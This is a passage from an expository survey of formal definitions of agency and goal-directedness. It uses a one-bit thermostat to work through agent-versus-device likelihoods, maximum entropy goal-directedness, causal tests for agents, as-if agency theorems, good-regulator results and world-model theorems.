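Universal intelligence and the worst-case measure both score what an agent achieves. Another group of definitions scores how well a goal predicts what the agent does, even if the agent achieves little. These definitions quantify Dennett's intentional stance. Each requires a baseline to compare the goal with, such as a mechanical rule or pure chance.

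### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system with inputs and outputs. A device follows an input-output rule directly, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal in its environment. An observer records what the system does and calculates how probable its outputs were under each description.

For the device description, the observer lists possible rules and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each rule assigns some probability to the recorded outputs, given the inputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device likelihood. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because each extra rule leaves less weight for the others.

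For the agent description, the observer lists goals instead of rules and weights them in the same way. For each goal, the observer calculates the best action at every step and assumes that the agent usually takes it but sometimes makes a mistake. The error rate is unknown, so the observer averages over all rates from 0 to 1. The weighted average over the goals is the agent likelihood.

Bayes' rule then combines the two. If both descriptions start with a probability of one half:

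P(agent) = agent likelihood ÷ (agent likelihood + device likelihood)

### Six walks on a grid

Orseau and colleagues compared the two kinds of description on a triangle that moves in four directions around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent description had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device description had rules that depend only on which way the triangle last moved and what is in the square ahead (a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing). With four possible moves in each of these 24 situations, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, error-free rules.

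If the observer starts with no opinion about how the device responds in a situation, a simple formula gives the average over all rules without listing them. Suppose the triangle has been in that situation T times and made a certain move k times. The probability that it makes that move next time is (k + 1)/(T + 4). The probability that it makes that move the first six times is therefore 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9, or 1/84. Under pure guessing, it would be 1/4,096.

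The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower numbers are better. A difference of 1 means the description with the lower number makes the walk about 2.7 times as probable as the other does.

| Walk | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
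| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random movement | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The roundabout route to the balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence that the walker is an agent than the direct route is. The balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule predicts the route badly. The longer walk also has more steps at which the predictions of the goal-based and mechanistic descriptions can differ.

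The wall-following result depends on which goals are on the list. The agent description included only goals involving balloons, but someone watching that walk might say the triangle wants to avoid walls. Adding a suitable goal would narrow the gap. Orseau and colleagues argue that the walk stops looking like the behaviour of an agent anyway once one notices the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

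The fifth walk looks like an agent's only if agents can switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent's figure is 92.1, much worse than the device's. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Each switch lowers the likelihood, which stops the agent description from explaining every detour as a new goal.

For random movement, the method gives "device" a 92% probability, but neither description fits well. Guessing each of the 100 moves at random would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description. Bayes' rule only compares the descriptions it is given, so one can have a high probability and still describe the system poorly.

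### The thermostat runs out of evidence

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between the two descriptions, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. They contrast it with AlphaGo's policy network. Like the thermostat, the network is purely reactive when it picks a move without searching ahead, but its rule is an enormous list of numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, is easy to state.

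The calculation for the one-bit thermostat is short. Suppose the four reactive rules have a weight of 1/4 each, and three goals (a cold room, a room in the middle, and a hot room) have a weight of 1/3 each. Nobody makes mistakes, and the prior odds are even. The cold goal requires "always off", the middle goal "heat when cold", and the hot goal "always on". Once the observer has seen how "heat when cold" responds to both readings, only one rule and one goal are left, so

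P(agent) = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, or about 57%

The remaining rule and the remaining goal predict the same outputs, so watching the thermostat for another year wouldn't change this number. It stays the same from the first step onward. If the sensor first reads cold and the heater goes on, two of the four rules and two of the three goals are still possible, which gives (2/3) ÷ (2/3 + 2/4) = 4/7.

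A heater stuck on also ends at 4/7, because "always on" serves the hot goal just as well as "heat when cold" serves the middle one. "Heat when warm" ends at 0, but only because none of the three goals fits it. If the observer adds a fourth goal, keeping the room out of the middle, all four policies end at 1/2.

These numbers come almost entirely from the two lists. For any policy that serves one of the three goals, the complete evidence multiplies the prior odds by 4/3. An observer who starts with a 10% probability that the thermostat is an agent ends at 13%, and one who starts at 90% ends at 92%. A narrow agent has so few possible behaviours that the evidence soon runs out, and after that the conclusion depends on the observer's prior.

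Allowing for mistakes makes the thermostat more likely to be classed as an agent, but this effect comes from another choice of prior. With the formulas from the grid trials, a thermostat that has alternated perfectly between heating and resting has a 90% probability of being an agent after 100 steps and 99% after 1,000. The probability rises because the device has a separate unknown error rate for each reading, while the agent has a single error rate for everything, so a perfect record is less probable for the device. If every rule and every goal had the same small error rate, the probability would settle at 4/7 again.

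A wider input channel can strengthen the case for an agent. A thermostat with ten possible readings has 1,024 reactive rules. If one of the three goals requires exactly the rule that the observer sees, the probability of "agent" is 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%. Giving every rule equal weight exaggerates the case for the agent, because "heat below a certain reading" is an unusually simple kind of rule. If the observer considers only the eleven rules of that kind, the probability falls to 11/14, or 79%.

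Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to the method on similar grounds. If a system makes a single two-way choice, its policy already has a very short description, and no goal can shorten it further. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it can attribute a purpose to a system that fits one by chance, as in their example of a rock that is the right size to block a pipe.

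Including every computable rule and giving shorter ones more weight, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments, would avoid hand-picked lists but limit how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. Orseau and colleagues consider this approach and point out that a program containing a goal and a general-purpose planner is itself an input-output rule. An agent's description as a device is therefore longer than its description as an agent only by the length of the planner.

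They also consider giving less weight to rules that take a long time to compute. This creates the opposite problem. Almost everything may look like an agent, because planning time isn't counted against the agent description. They suggest compensating by penalising long goals twice as heavily.

### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the device and ask how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it for a given goal, one first finds, for every level of success that is possible, the most random policy that reaches it. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how successful it is, and including every level allows for clumsy agents. One then picks the policy π′ from this set that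 best predicts the real agent:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log₂ π′(action | what the agent observes) − log₂ (1 ÷ number of actions) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the real agent does.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse's score is therefore 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that walks at random scores 0.

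Each decision adds at most log₂ of the number of available actions to the score, because no prediction can have a probability above 1 and so the first logarithm is never positive. The limit is 2 bits per decision with four actions, and 1 bit for an agent with a one-bit output. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy reaches the limit if it is the unique best or unique worst policy for the goal.

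For the thermostat, suppose the room is equally likely to be at 2 or 3, and the goal concerns the temperature one step later.

| Policy | Goal: stay between 2 and 3 | Goal: be as warm as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 1 bit | 0 |
| Heat when warm | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always on | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always off | 0 | 1 bit |
| Random switching | 0 | 0 |

A thermostat that heats when warm gets as high an MEG score for comfort as one that heats when cold, because it fails so reliably. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's result is to be an accident. They also offer a signed version that distinguishes the two thermostats by giving negative scores to policies that do worse than random.

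If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure uses whichever goal in a chosen set gives the highest score. All four deterministic policies then score 1 bit, so a working thermostat ties with a heater stuck on or off. Any such measure has to stop people from inventing a goal to match each policy. MacDermott and colleagues do this by allowing only goals about chosen variables, such as states of the environment, and not about actions. In a room this simple, that restriction rules out very little, because a change from 2 to 3 shows that the heater was on.

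Unlike the agent-device probability, MEG keeps growing as the thermostat runs. After ten steps in the comfort band, "heat when cold" scores 10 bits. Each further correct step is evidence against random switching, but not against a mechanical rule. The heater stuck on can also score 10 bits for the goal of making the room hot, even though "always on" predicts its behaviour perfectly without any reference to heat. MEG can therefore show that behaviour isn't accidental, but not that a goal explains it better than a mechanism.

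Easier goals lower the score. If the comfort band is 2 to 4 instead of 2 to 3, the thermostat's score for one step falls to half a bit, because at 3 the heater can now be on or off without the temperature leaving the band. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a windy gridworld with a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, in units of about 1.44 bits. When they used the method to find a goal instead of specifying one, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

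### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures like these can't be objective. In one example, the mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering, and MEG gives the mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. Cutting the wire between a thermostat and its heater likewise reduces the thermostat's score to 0.

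Their more general objection is that nobody can say exactly which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The same problem arises with the thermostat, because the goals "stay between 2 and 3" and "change temperature at every step without leaving 2 and 3" require identical actions, and both receive the full score.

MacDermott and colleagues describe maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goals, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals. This reading seems right, because two observers who agree on the variables and the possible goals will calculate the same score, but they can't use the score to decide which variables to choose.

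### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so testing for agency takes more than observation. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slides the way it intended with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, these numbers swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will now try to go left, whereas a rock in a pipe stays the same whatever happens to the pipe.

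The formal version represents these changes as interventions on the causal rules of the environment that the system can learn about, for example through repeated trials. It also distinguishes the system's goal from the means to it. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. If the mouse's choices have no effect on anything, it should stop adapting altogether.

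Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a thermostat by imagining that its heater cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat would keep following its old rule, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, they say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the finished policy fails the test but the training process passes.

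The same reasoning extends to evolution. A bacterium with a fixed response to sugar fails the test, because it would keep responding the same way even if that carried it away from food. A population of bacteria might pass, because over many generations selection would favour a different response. This fits the definition only loosely, since the proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they respond optimally to every change, which neither engineers nor natural selection can achieve.

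The altered heater also provides the evidence that the agent-device comparison lacked. In the normal room, the rule "heat when cold" and the goal of keeping the room in the middle predict the same outputs. If "on" cools the room, an agent that wants the middle and knows about the change must switch on when the reading is warm. An agent that wants heat must stay off, and one that wants cold must stay on. None of the three goals now predicts a thermostat that still switches on only when the reading is cold, so the probability of "agent" falls from 4/7 to 0. The observer can still explain the thermostat by its goal only by supposing that it has a false belief about the heater.

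Even a very small system can pass a test of whether its policy adapts to the effects of its actions. Win-stay, lose-shift, a learner with only two states, settles on whichever of two options always gives a reward. If each choice counts as a separate trial, its policy adapts and it passes. But if the policy is the whole rule, including what to do after each reward, the policy never changes and the learner fails.

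MacDermott and colleagues raise a general form of this objection. Someone has to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules that govern other variables, before the method can be applied. The same causal model can be written with or without these labels, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. It also gives a yes or no rather than a degree. But they concede that MEG can score two almost identical policies very differently if one different action at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that testing how a system responds to interventions might help to separate real goals from coincidental ones.

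### When the goal is simpler than the policy

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, an essay on an online forum, describes a "degeneracy problem": the essay points out that, for some goals, very simple agents are optimal without doing anything that people would call intelligent. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has a definition that deals with this by requiring the goal to be much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if one can find a goal U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

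K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here K is description length in bits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ζ₀ and the beliefs ζ, where ζ₀ is a standard mixture of all computable environments, weighted towards simple ones. The definition therefore measures how many more bits it takes to describe a successful policy than to describe the goal and the beliefs.

Every deterministic policy is optimal for the trivial goal of doing exactly what that policy does. But describing this goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is close to 0.

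The definition still has a loophole, because "calculate the best action for U and ζ" can itself be a short description of a policy. Kosoy's first version closed it by also penalizing computing time and memory. Kosoy later concluded that the definition also makes sense without those penalties, but then only a policy that no program can compute has unlimited goal-directed intelligence.

For the one-bit thermostat, specifying one of the four policies takes 2 bits, and specifying one of the three goals takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If specifying the beliefs takes no bits, g is the difference, 0.42 bits. This equals log₂(4/3), where 4/3 is the same ratio as in the agent-device comparison. However, "heat when warm" also has a g of 0.42 bits, because every policy on the list takes 2 bits and no shorter one could do as well.

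As with description length, changing the programming language changes g by at most a fixed number of bits. Kosoy sees this as an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure, but that number can easily be larger than 0.42, so the definition is of little use for a thermostat.

### Language models

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a simpler ratio that is easier to estimate for large systems. They divide the probability that optimising a randomly chosen reward produces a policy by the probability of picking that policy at random. With the three goals and four policies above, the thermostat's ratio is (1/3) ÷ (1/4), which is again 4/3.

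Nobody can list the policies of a language model, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate a related ratio from the model's internal activity. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one random token in each text. They treated the second kind of training as a stand-in for pursuing a distant goal. The classifier could still tell the two kinds of model apart on a different set of problems. The kind of training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but whether the trace has anything to do with goals depends on how good the stand-in is.

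MEG is hard to apply directly to a language model's text. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the text itself is the target, MEG reveals little about the model's goals, because any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for producing its own output. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method by Tom Everitt and others, which measures what a model can do in controlled tasks, then calculates the best it could achieve with those abilities. Comparing that best result with the model's actual performance helps distinguish a model that isn't pursuing a goal from one that can't reach it.

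## Can every system be interpreted as an agent?

The measures in the previous section test whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanism or chance does. A more permissive approach, known as "as-if" agency, requires only that some combination of goals and beliefs fit the behaviour. Simon McGregor proposed in 2017 that a system is an as-if agent if its effects on its surroundings roughly match the decisions that a formal theory of rationality would recommend. This definition leaves open whether the system is also a true agent. Later theorems show that almost every system satisfies the as-if criterion.

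### A goal for every policy

McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, including what it would do after inputs it never receives. The theorist invents an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, this environment may also produce a success signal, which the system can't see. A policy is optimal for this environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it lives in this environment and wanting a success there, even if its real environment is completely different.

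Without further conditions, every system can be interpreted as having a goal. If every policy has a success probability of zero, then every policy is optimal. Such a goal doesn't explain a system's behaviour, because any behaviour would fit it. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a policy is the only optimal one for some environment and goal. They prove that this is possible exactly when the policy is deterministic.

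A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because its chance of success is an average over deterministic policies. Suppose a heater tosses a coin to decide whether to start on or off, then follows fixed rules. Its chance of success is the mean of the chances for two heaters that follow the same rules, one that always starts on and one that always starts off, so at least one of these does at least as well as the heater with the coin.

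For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that tests whether a system follows it. As long as the system does exactly what the policy would do, the environment sends a random sensor value at every step and produces a success with probability 3/4. After a single deviation, no success can occur again.

Suppose the chosen policy is "heat when cold", and the environment sends cold and warm readings with equal probability. The one-bit thermostat is then certain to succeed eventually. A heater stuck on responds wrongly to half the readings. Let f be its probability of never succeeding. To never succeed, it must first miss a success, which has probability 1/4, and then either lose any chance of success or start again and still never succeed. The first two outcomes after a miss, losing any chance and starting again, each have probability 1/2, so f = 1/4 × (1/2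 + 1/2 × f), which gives f = 1/7.

| Policy | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 1 |
| Always on | 6/7 |
| Always off | 6/7 |
| Random switching | 6/7 |
| Heat when warm | 3/4 |

One can build the same kind of environment for each of the other three reactive policies. In the environment for "always on", the stuck heater's policy is the only optimal one.

According to the theorem, the only visible feature that distinguishes systems that are optimal for some goal is that they don't act at random. A stuck heater has this feature as much as a chess program does, so it is hard to recognise agents by their behaviour alone. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for tests like Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. The theorem doesn't refute those tests, which weigh explanations instead of asking whether one exists, but it means that their results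 depend entirely on the weights.

More natural environments rarely single out one policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that an environment can do this only if every sensor value stays possible at every step and the system can never be sure that it has already succeeded. Otherwise, in some situations the system could do anything without lowering its chance of success. The room in the running example fails the first condition. Suppose each step in the comfort band brings a success with probability 3/4, and leaving the band rules out success for good. A thermostat that starts at 2 or 3 never reads "cold" twice in a row, so a device that heats when cold but would switch off after two cold readings in a row does equally well.

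### Beliefs that change over time

An interpretation that fits a system now should still fit after the system has received new information. McGregor and colleagues show that it does if the observer updates the attributed beliefs with Bayes' rule, using the latest action and sensor value and assuming that no success has occurred so far, even if one probably has.

Suppose a system's first step succeeds 90% of the time and puts it in situation X. The other 10% of the time, the step fails and puts it in situation Y. The system's sensors don't distinguish X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A system whose goal is at least one success should choose B, because it has already succeeded if it is in X. B raises its chance of reaching that goal to 100%, while A leaves it at 90%. An observer who explains this choice by the system's beliefs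 has to treat the system as certain that it is in Y, although a neutral bystander would give Y a probability of only 10%.

McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering" because the belief now includes part of the goal. An observer who dislikes it can instead attribute a different environment, in which success can happen only once, and update the beliefs by the ordinary version of Bayes' rule. Under this interpretation, the system is 90% sure that it is in X but believes that it has nothing more to gain there. Both descriptions predict identical behaviour, so no behavioural experiment could decide between them.

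These attributions also don't describe how a system thinks. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues' framework treats these as the same belief, because each is true exactly when the other is. The guarantee about updating can fail when memory is limited, as it does for an absent-minded driver who can't remember how many motorway exits they have passed.

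*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* applies the as-if approach to a machine's internal states. The observer assigns each state of a Moore machine a set of probabilities for the hidden facts of some decision problem. The interpretation is consistent if the probabilities change with each input as Bayes' rule requires, and if the machine's output in each state is the best action given those probabilities and the problem's rewards. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

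The worked example uses a decision problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. Like the thermostat, the machine has a one-bit input and a one-bit output, but its internal state can be any number m from 0 to 1. The observer reads m as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 rather than 2. The machine gives output 1 when m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If m starts at 0.5, an input of 1 moves it to 0.648 and an input of 2 moves it to 0.12. A second input of 2 moves m from 0.12 to about 0.105, which changes the output from 2 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for Sondik's problem.

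The beliefs in such an interpretation have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, an observer can still describe the thermostat as believing that heating warms the room.

### Every good regulator has a model

Virgo and colleagues connect attributed beliefs to success in a particular environment. The observer reads the beliefs from the regulating set, the joint states within the good set that a good regulator never leaves. When the agent is in internal state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states y that the set pairs with x:

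ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in the regulating set

The function ψ is the belief map. The beliefs it assigns have no probabilities and only separate what the agent considers possible from what it rules out.

To be consistent, the beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. A reasoner who knows that the environment is in one of several states works out which states could follow from each after the chosen action, then rules out the results that don't match the new sensor value. The reasoner may forget information and so keep more possibilities than necessary, but must never rule out one that is still possible.

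To prove this, suppose the agent is in state x and the environment is in a state y that the agent considers possible. Then (x, y) is in the regulating set. The system never leaves this set, so the next pair, (x′, y′), is also in it. Therefore the agent considers y′ possible when it is in x′. This holds for every y that the agent considered possible in x, so the update never rules out a state that could follow from one of them.

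The argument also works in reverse, since consistent beliefs about the real environment define a set of pairs that the system never leaves. The agent always believes that its goal is satisfied because the regulating set lies inside the good set, and it has at least one state in which its beliefs aren't contradictory because the regulating set isn't empty.

For the comfort band, the one-bit thermostat's regulating set consists of the pairs (cold, 2) and (warm, 3), so an observer may credit it with knowing the exact temperature. The sensor alone provides less information, because a cold reading fits both 1 and 2, and a warm one fits 3, 4 and 5. The rest of the information comes from the choice of regulating set, which leaves out 1, 4 and 5.

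With a wider good set, the observer can choose a larger regulating set and give the same thermostat vaguer beliefs:

| Good set | Regulating set | Belief after a cold reading | Belief after a warm reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | (cold, 2), (warm, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | The same pairs and (warm, 4) | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 1 to 5 | Every temperature with its own reading | 1 or 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |

When all five temperatures count as good, the thermostat also loses information. If the reading changes from cold to warm, a careful reasoner would infer that the temperature is exactly 3, but the thermostat's memory records only that the room is warm.

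The more precise beliefs can be false. If sunshine heats the room to 5, an observer using the narrow good set has to describe the thermostat as believing that the temperature is 3. The heater stays off and the room cools to 4, which gives another warm reading. This contradicts the belief, because a room at 3 would have cooled to 2 and read cold. The thermostat does not use this evidence. It keeps the heater off, and one step later the temperature is 3 and the belief is true again.

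### The doorstop and the timer

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has no sensor and only one internal state. It achieves its goal by existing, so it is a good regulator and has a model of its environment. The model may be complicated, but the belief attributed to the doorstop is always the same, that the door is in one of the good states and will stay in one. They call this a trivial interpretation and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs change with the evidence.

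They suggest that the detective is more "intertwined" with the environment than the doorstop, but they don't define a measure of this. Counting how often the beliefs change wouldn't be enough. The timer that switches the heater at alternate steps, whatever the reading, has a regulating set with the pairs (on, 2) and (off, 3), so it gets the same two beliefs as the thermostat, and they change at the same times. Unlike the thermostat, the timer can't recover from a disturbance, but the definition of a good regulator doesn't require that.

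The theorem replaces a well-known claim by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They used "model" to mean, roughly, a simplified copy whose states correspond to those of the original. They concluded that designing a regulator without first building a model was pointless. Researchers in artificial life later built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

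Conant and Ashby's proof has a gap, because it covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that even for these it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as the model, although it might give the same action in every state. A heater stuck on is an excellent regulator when judged by predictability, because it brings the room to 5 and leaves no uncertainty about the temperature.

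Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, but the regulator's model now depends partly on the observer's choices. The observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which regulating set describes how it achieves that goal. Virgo and colleagues suggest that studying all possible choices together, or scoring them numerically, might remove this dependence on the observer. One might also find biological reasons to prefer some choices, for instance by counting a state as good if the system still exists in it.

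### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues generalise from choices like these. They adopt four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a prior commitment to check each condition, and they call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

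The thermostat's boundary may or may not include the furnace. Deciding whether a system is the source of its own actions requires a list of causal variables, and the system may count as an agent with one list but not with another. Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. The rule "heat when cold" is adaptive if any response to an input counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

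This is a good case that attributing agency requires choices. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency yet and describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave open whether some frames are better than others, and mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as a possible way to choose.

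Rajcic and Søgaard, who had argued that behavioural measures depend on how one describes the goal, also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This classifier did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because different networks can reach the same goal in very different ways.

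The weights still contain information about the task, but in a form that the classifiers in the experiment didn't find. The weights determine how a network classifies examples, so one could usually find out what it had learned by giving it examples from both tasks and seeing which ones it classified correctly.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument against the idea that goals are purely internal. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while noticing only that it wants something yellow. Its search is then for cheese partly because of its surroundings. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They don't object to using such scores as long as people state the assumptions behind them.

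### Preferring simpler interpretations

One reply to the relativists is that some interpretations are better than others. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't rank interpretations, but they doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying the agent believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. Virgo and colleagues add that observers aren't completely free to choose an interpretation, because the patterns that make one possible are real features of the system's behavior.

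Kosoy requires a goal to be much simpler than the policies that achieve it. This would rule out the testing environments, since each one contains the whole policy it tests for. The requirement is of little use for the one-bit thermostat, because its policy is already about as short as any goal.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that a ranking will have to account for limited cognitive resources. Their definition of optimality allows for this by comparing a policy only with others of the same kind, such as policies that use the same amount of memory, but they have only begun to explore the idea.

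### Agents with many goals

The observer has much less freedom in interpreting a system that can pursue many different goals on request. Richens and colleagues study an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. It can see the state of its environment, which has finitely many states, and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the length of the longest series. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

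An observer can find out how the environment works by offering this agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a heater works 70% of the time. The agent can press the left button and win if the heater works at most k times in the next ten attempts, or press the right button and win if it works more than k times. With k = 6, the left bet wins only 35% of the time, so a good agent presses right. With k = 7, it wins 62% of the time, so the agent presses left. The observer can infer the heater's reliability from this switch at seven out of ten.

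Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment, using nothing but the agent's policy. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the heater, a perfect agent with a depth of 101 gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same bound at a depth of 1,001. So even a rather unsuccessful agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

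Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. The result for random agents holds only if they achieve more than half the best possible success rate, since an agent that knows nothing can win half the time by tossing a coin between two opposite bets. Cifuentes also showed that a narrower range of goals is enough.

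These theorems limit what an observer can attribute to an agent. Earlier results in decision theory let an observer assign a model of the world to almost any behaviour, perhaps even to purely random choices, without showing that the agent had learned anything true. The method of Richens and colleagues instead recovers the real environment's probabilities. The observer still has to name the states and goals, but a competent agent's policy is then consistent with only one approximate model of the environment. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

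The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat because it has a single goal and no input for receiving another. Suppose its heater sometimes fails, and the room cools by one degree each time. "Heat when cold" is the best of the four reactive policies whether the heater works 70% or 90% of the time, so the heater's reliability can't be inferred from the policy. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with many goals if it only looks one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't have learned any of the environment's probabilities.

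### Two equally fit animats

If behaviour doesn't settle whether something is an agent, its internal structure might. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compared "animats", artificial creatures that evolved in a computer simulation. Each animat had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain was a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of these 13, the brains had feedback connections.

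Albantakis examines two of the perfect animats. In one, signals pass only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, the hidden elements also affect each other. An observer could describe both animats as trying to catch small blocks, and this description would predict their success equally well.

Albantakis distinguishes them with integrated information theory, which its supporters developed as a theory of consciousness. Its measure Φ (phi) is roughly how much a system loses when divided at its weakest point. Φ is zero for a network that only passes signals forwards, because some part is always unaffected by the rest. The two connected hidden elements have a Φ above zero. In Albantakis's view, they form a unit with a boundary of its own, whereas any boundary around part of the other brain is the observer's invention.

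If this is right, the system itself determines where the agent ends, so the observer doesn't have to choose. This doesn't settle what the agent's goal is. Albantakis accepts that the animats are still far from having goals of their own, and calculates that the integrated pair contains at most three mechanisms that could make a distinction. Integration also isn't necessary for success, since a large enough feedforward network could in principle do any task. However, animats in a harder environment evolved more integrated brains, and feedback can reduce the number of elements and connections needed.

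The one-bit thermostat's next state depends only on the reading, so it only passes signals forwards and, on this account, has no boundary of its own. Albantakis also describes a measure of how much information a brain's internal state contains about the surroundings beyond what the sensors currently provide. The thermostat scores zero because its memory is a copy of the reading.

This doesn't contradict the observer who credits the thermostat with knowing the exact temperature. Anyone who knows that the room is in the comfort band can work out the temperature from the reading, but the thermostat doesn't store that knowledge about the room.

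### The agent structure problem

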